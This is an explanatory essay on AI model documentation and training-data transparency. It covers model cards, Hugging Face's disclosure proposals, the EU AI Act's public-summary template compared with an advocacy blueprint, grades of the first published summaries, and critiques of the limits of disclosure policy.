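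Even the developers who did this work received little encouragement. One never got any feedback on a section about bias and limitations, and another said people thought such a section was good but not necessary. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 37.5% of users called documentation critical when choosing a model. But when users picked their three main worries about reusing models, 42% chose performance that falls short of the developer's claims and only 20% chose hidden bias. Users do want documentation, but mainly to find out whether a model works. The indirect stakeholders considered in the 2021 paper rarely choose which model to download, so they have little influence on what developers write.

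### Automatic checks and prompts

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want platforms to run a check similar to GitHub's check for security problems in the software a project depends on. It would assess whether a repository needs to report on AI Act compliance, look for that reporting, and prompt the owner if it is missing. The platform could also supply templates and use a language model to help add the missing text. Stalnaker and colleagues also call for automatic checks for inconsistencies. An earlier proposal, *Compliance Cards*, would combine information about a project's models and datasets to predict whether the whole project complies.

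GEM's organisers had made cards compulsory. *GEMv2* (2022) reports that, after reviewing the cards written with their 2021 template, they decided they also needed a process for validating completeness and quality. They replaced the text file and separate guide with an interactive form, whose structured answers made the cards easier to compare. For example, 20 cards listed personal information as unlikely or definitely absent, and 10 listed it as likely or definitely present.

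Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking documentation for gaps. Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which three language models read a model's public documentation, rate each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and settle the rating by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The system can find vague or missing answers, but it doesn't test whether detailed answers are true.

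Accuracy is harder to check. Kadasi and colleagues tried to verify the performance scores on sentiment-analysis cards, but almost none of the cards specified the data behind the score, so the researchers tested the models on other datasets from similar fields. About 88% of the models did worse than their cards reported. Kadasi and colleagues took this as overstatement, but a model can do worse on unfamiliar data even if its original score was correct. Requiring cards to name the test data for every score would make it possible to check the scores directly.

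Many users would go further than prompts and make a model card template mandatory, which was among the three changes users most wanted in Ajibode and colleagues' survey. One wrote, "HF already has a model card format, enforcing it is a small step." Publishers, who would have to fill in the template, preferred standard names for models, enforced version numbers and a diagram of how models descend from one another.

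Prompts should work best for information the uploader knows but has left out, such as a dataset's language or licence. They will not help uploaders who do not know where their data came from, and a language model that drafts the missing section could mislead readers by replacing a placeholder with plausible guesses. Developers who are withholding details of copyrighted training data can ignore a prompt as easily as an empty heading, unless the platform or a regulator intervenes.

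## Public summaries of training data

Jernite was already calling for legislation by 2023. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* argued that developers should have to publish a minimum of information about their training data, because the largest companies were volunteering less and less. In 2019, Google released everything needed to rebuild the training dataset for its T5 model. In 2021 and 2022, Google and DeepMind published datasheets and some analysis for large models, but in 2023 Google published only one sentence about the data for PaLM 2. OpenAI gave no information about the pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its latest models. Meta cut its description of Llama 2's data to a paragraph and a page of analysis, after a copyright lawsuit cited the books used to train the first Llama.

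Jernite accepted that a single company may have commercial and legal reasons to keep its training data secret, but outsiders then have to study substitutes. The Washington Post, for example, analysed Google's public C4 dataset because it had no access to the data behind ChatGPT.

The post tied disclosure to rights that people in the EU already had. They can ask a company to delete their personal data, but first they need to know that the company has it. Copyright owners can opt out of having their works mined for data, but they have little reason to invest in opt-outs if they can't see whether developers respect them.

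### A minimum standard

In February 2024 Jernite made the argument to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Their statement, in Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, separates good practice from a minimum that every developer could meet. Good practice includes datasheets, dataset statistics and direct access to the data. Jernite wanted regulators to encourage these and require them for sensitive uses, but thought they would be hard to impose on everyone, including open and collaborative projects.

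The minimum summary would list every dataset used to develop a system, from pre-training data to evaluation benchmarks, with its size and purpose. It would also list the sources of the data, the conditions under which the developer obtained it, and what each source contributed to each dataset.

Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot from a web crawl, posts on a patients' forum and a licensed set of exam questions. If the exam questions are in both the training data and the benchmark, the chatbot's exam score is probably inflated. A plain list of sources wouldn't show whether the questions are in both or only in the benchmark, which is why Jernite wanted to know which source went into which dataset.

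The forum's users would also learn from the lists that the company had taken posts from their site. The lists would not show whether the company had removed names, or force it to delete anything. Jernite therefore called the standard insufficient for full accountability, but also called it necessary because without it the patients would not know which company to ask, and a regulator would not know there was anything to investigate.

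### The 2024 blueprint

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the law's preamble, the summary should help people exercise their rights while taking due account of trade secrets. The Act left the required level of detail to the template.

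Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed*, drew up a blueprint for public summaries of training data. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller work at the think tank Open Future, and Maximilian Gahntz works at the Mozilla Foundation. They thanked Jernite and 13 other people for feedback. Like Jernite's statement, the blueprint distinguishes between a source, where data comes from, and a dataset, the processed collection that a developer trains on.

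The preamble names only copyright holders as an example of who might need the summary. Warso and colleagues added people with privacy claims, researchers, people facing discrimination, smaller competitors, consumers and children. This wider range of interests justifies a more detailed summary. A publisher may only want to know whether its website is in the data, while a researcher studying bias needs to know the mix of languages and which filters were applied.

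Warso and colleagues argued that developers should not be able to use trade secrets as a blanket excuse for withholding information. Jernite agreed, writing in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* that the law called for consideration of trade secrets "but not an absolute deference". Warso and colleagues also wanted the questions to be simple enough for developers with few resources to answer.

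The variety of the data makes it hard to keep the form simple. The blueprint has separate questions for each type of source. For web crawls, they cover how the crawler chose its links and which domains supplied the most material. For licensed data, they cover who the supplier was and whether the deal was exclusive, and for user data, which products collected it. Jernite's reason for separating the questions was that a single format would hide the details that matter in each case. For example, whether a licensing deal is exclusive matters a lot to a competitor, but the question doesn't apply to a web crawl.

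### What a list of domains reveals

Jernite used FineWeb, a public dataset of web text released in 2024, to show how much of a dataset a list of its top domains could cover. FineWeb has pages from 4 million domains. The top 100 supply 5% of the pages, the top 1,000 supply 13%, and the top 10,000, or 0.25% of the domains, supply 28%.

Software can easily produce such a list, and the developer does not have to guess what readers will want to know. A newspaper can look for its own site, and a researcher can visit the sites near the top to see which countries or political views they represent.

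The other 72% of pages come from about 3.99 million domains outside the list. The owner of a small blog that isn't among the 10,000 listed domains therefore learns almost nothing about whether the dataset includes it. Lengthening the list adds coverage slowly, because the domains ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 each supply less than 0.002% of the pages on average. Even when a domain is listed, a person may not be able to tell whether the dataset includes their words, since a large forum has many contributors and the dataset may include only some of its pages.

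### The Commission's template

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The template uses much the same categories of data as the blueprint but requires less information about most of them.

| | Blueprint, June 2024 | Commission template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | Number of works or tokens (words or parts of words), and gigabytes | One of three ranges per medium; the middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
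| Scraped websites | Top 5% or 100,000 domains for each medium | Top 10% of domains across all media; for small and medium-sized firms, 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
| Licensed data | Supplier, licence and whether the deal is exclusive | Whether there are any deals, and for which media |
| Individual datasets | All of them, with each one's share of the training data | Large public datasets, and private ones that are already publicly known |
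| Filtering | Methods, in enough detail to show the reasons for them | General description of measures against illegal content |

The rule on domains is the exception, at least for large companies. For a crawl the size of FineWeb, a large company would have to list 400,000 domains, more than the blueprint's 5% would require. A small company would have to list 1,000, which supply 13% of FineWeb's pages.

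However, the rule covers only pages that a provider scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Free public datasets compiled by others, including snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl, come under another heading, where the provider gives a name, a link and the general approach to selecting any part it used. A developer who trains on FineWeb or on a privately filtered copy of Common Crawl therefore lists no domains. This does little harm in the case of FineWeb, because anyone can download it and count the domains, but outsiders can't tell which Common Crawl pages a private filter kept.

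In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso welcomed the blueprint's influence on the template but wrote that the Commission had weakened the substance under industry lobbying. One objection is that the blueprint called for a separate list of domains for each medium, while the template calls for domains "in a representative manner across all modalities". A company could read this as permission to publish one combined list, in which text sites crowd out the sources of a model's images or video. Warso also expected the general descriptions to lead to boilerplate, such as a statement that the company used appropriate state-of-the-art filters.

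The Commission argues that it asked for specifics only where people need them to exercise a right. It required little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the agreements and already know about them. This reasoning works for those rightsholders, but it doesn't help a start-up find out whether a rival has exclusive access to a news archive. Jernite had given licensing deals as an example of where disclosure could reveal market concentration.

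The template also falls short of Jernite's minimum. It covers every stage of training but not evaluation data, and providers don't have to break down their sources by stage or reveal the mix. For the medical chatbot, the public would learn only that the company had licensed some text.

### What open-source providers owe, and when

Jernite co-wrote *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published two days after the duty began. It explains that providers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare the detailed documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. Open-source providers must still publish a training-data summary and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

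To qualify for the exemption, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and information on its use, and must not make money from the model. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the law treats as a systemic risk. The Act doesn't apply at all to models developed solely for scientific research, and according to the guide, it is unlikely to cover hobbyists' models.

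Someone who adapts another developer's model usually becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the summary covers only the new data. This suits the Hub, where many uploaders know little about the models they start from, but the public can learn about all the training data only if the original developer has published a summary too.

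The duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open Future warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to gain more time.

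### The first five summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries five months after the duty began. They found four, along with a Microsoft file for Phi-4 that resembled the template but lacked its title. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

They turned the template into 242 checks, gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the important ones more heavily. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act on it.

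| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Hugging Face passed, but it lost points for omitting a field about synthetic data and for using a web page that was hard to save. Only Microsoft failed. Its file had the answer "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" to the template's question about public data, and the section on user data was missing. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the file as its official summary.

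The grades mostly measure how well a provider completed the form. The template asks little about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trained its model only on licensed data, could earn an A for usefulness while disclosing relatively little.

The assessors were not entirely detached. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) acknowledges Mozilla's support, and Gahntz had co-written the blueprint. Hugging Face, one of the companies they graded, employs someone who advised on that blueprint. But the checks follow the Commission's template, and the paper gives scores for each section, so readers can compare the grades with the documents.

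### What the large developers have published since

The situation had changed by the time the Commission could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and 46 models apparently still lack one.

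All six large developers that had published no summaries in January now have at least one on the tracker. The summary for Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, while those for Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok 4.5 have a C for both. The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark all have a D+ for usefulness. The group found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

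In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Jernite had used FineWeb to argue for disclosing this information. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not list any of the domains it scraped. Most providers named Common Crawl as a source without giving the version, so readers could not work out which pages were available to the providers.

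Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information.

### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, agree with Jernite that disclosure alone is not enough, but they are more doubtful about its effects. They describe three fallacies, each of which overlooks a gap. The specification gap is between a policy's goal and the information needed to reach it, the enforcement gap is between what a law requires and what is enforced, and the impact gap is between publishing information and changing developers' behavior.

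Shen and colleagues match each goal with the least disclosure that would serve it. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book needs "membership access", their term for a way to check whether a given text is in the data. An auditor checking whether the data represents a population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Jernite's two lists are insufficient because they provide neither kind of access.

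Whether the lists are necessary depends on the question. With membership access, the novelist could check for the book without knowing any of the sources. But a researcher asking which communities a model learned from, or a regulator looking for exclusive deals, does not yet know what to search for and needs the lists to begin. Jernite's claim holds better for these open-ended investigations than for a search for one book.

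Shen and colleagues also question the premise behind the lists, which in Jernite's statement is that datasets define a model's strengths and weaknesses. They argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give under-represented examples more weight during training. A list of sources can therefore only suggest which biases to test for.

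They illustrate the enforcement gap with US food labels, a popular model for AI documentation. In 1994 regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the regulators gave up this kind of checking. Claims about training data are harder to verify, since a model may have learned from a text without reproducing it. An honest disclosure can also help someone sue the developer, so a company may prefer to risk a small penalty. California's training-data law, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

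The EU's fines are much larger, and the increase in summaries around August 2026 suggests that they had an effect. Jernite had argued that other forms of governance depend on disclosure, but here disclosure itself seems to have depended on a regulator with the power to punish. That power works best against missing or incomplete summaries, because the Commission has ruled out checking whether particular works are in the data. False answers would be easier to catch if they were specific, because a website's owner can compare a named crawler and its dates with the site's access records but can't check a phrase like "publicly available data".

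The impact gap depends partly on who reads the disclosures. The 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans overwhelm home buyers in the United States, and Shen and colleagues expect full accounts of training data to overwhelm ordinary users too. Even users who understood these accounts might find that every good model had learned from the same web pages. This objection applies less to Jernite's position, which relies on researchers, journalists and regulators to use the information, as Shen and colleagues also recommend.

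These readers also need a way to act on what they find. An EU publisher that opted out and then found its domain on a developer's list would have grounds for a complaint. If US courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the same list would not give an American publisher those grounds. As of August 2026, neither publisher had such a list to check.
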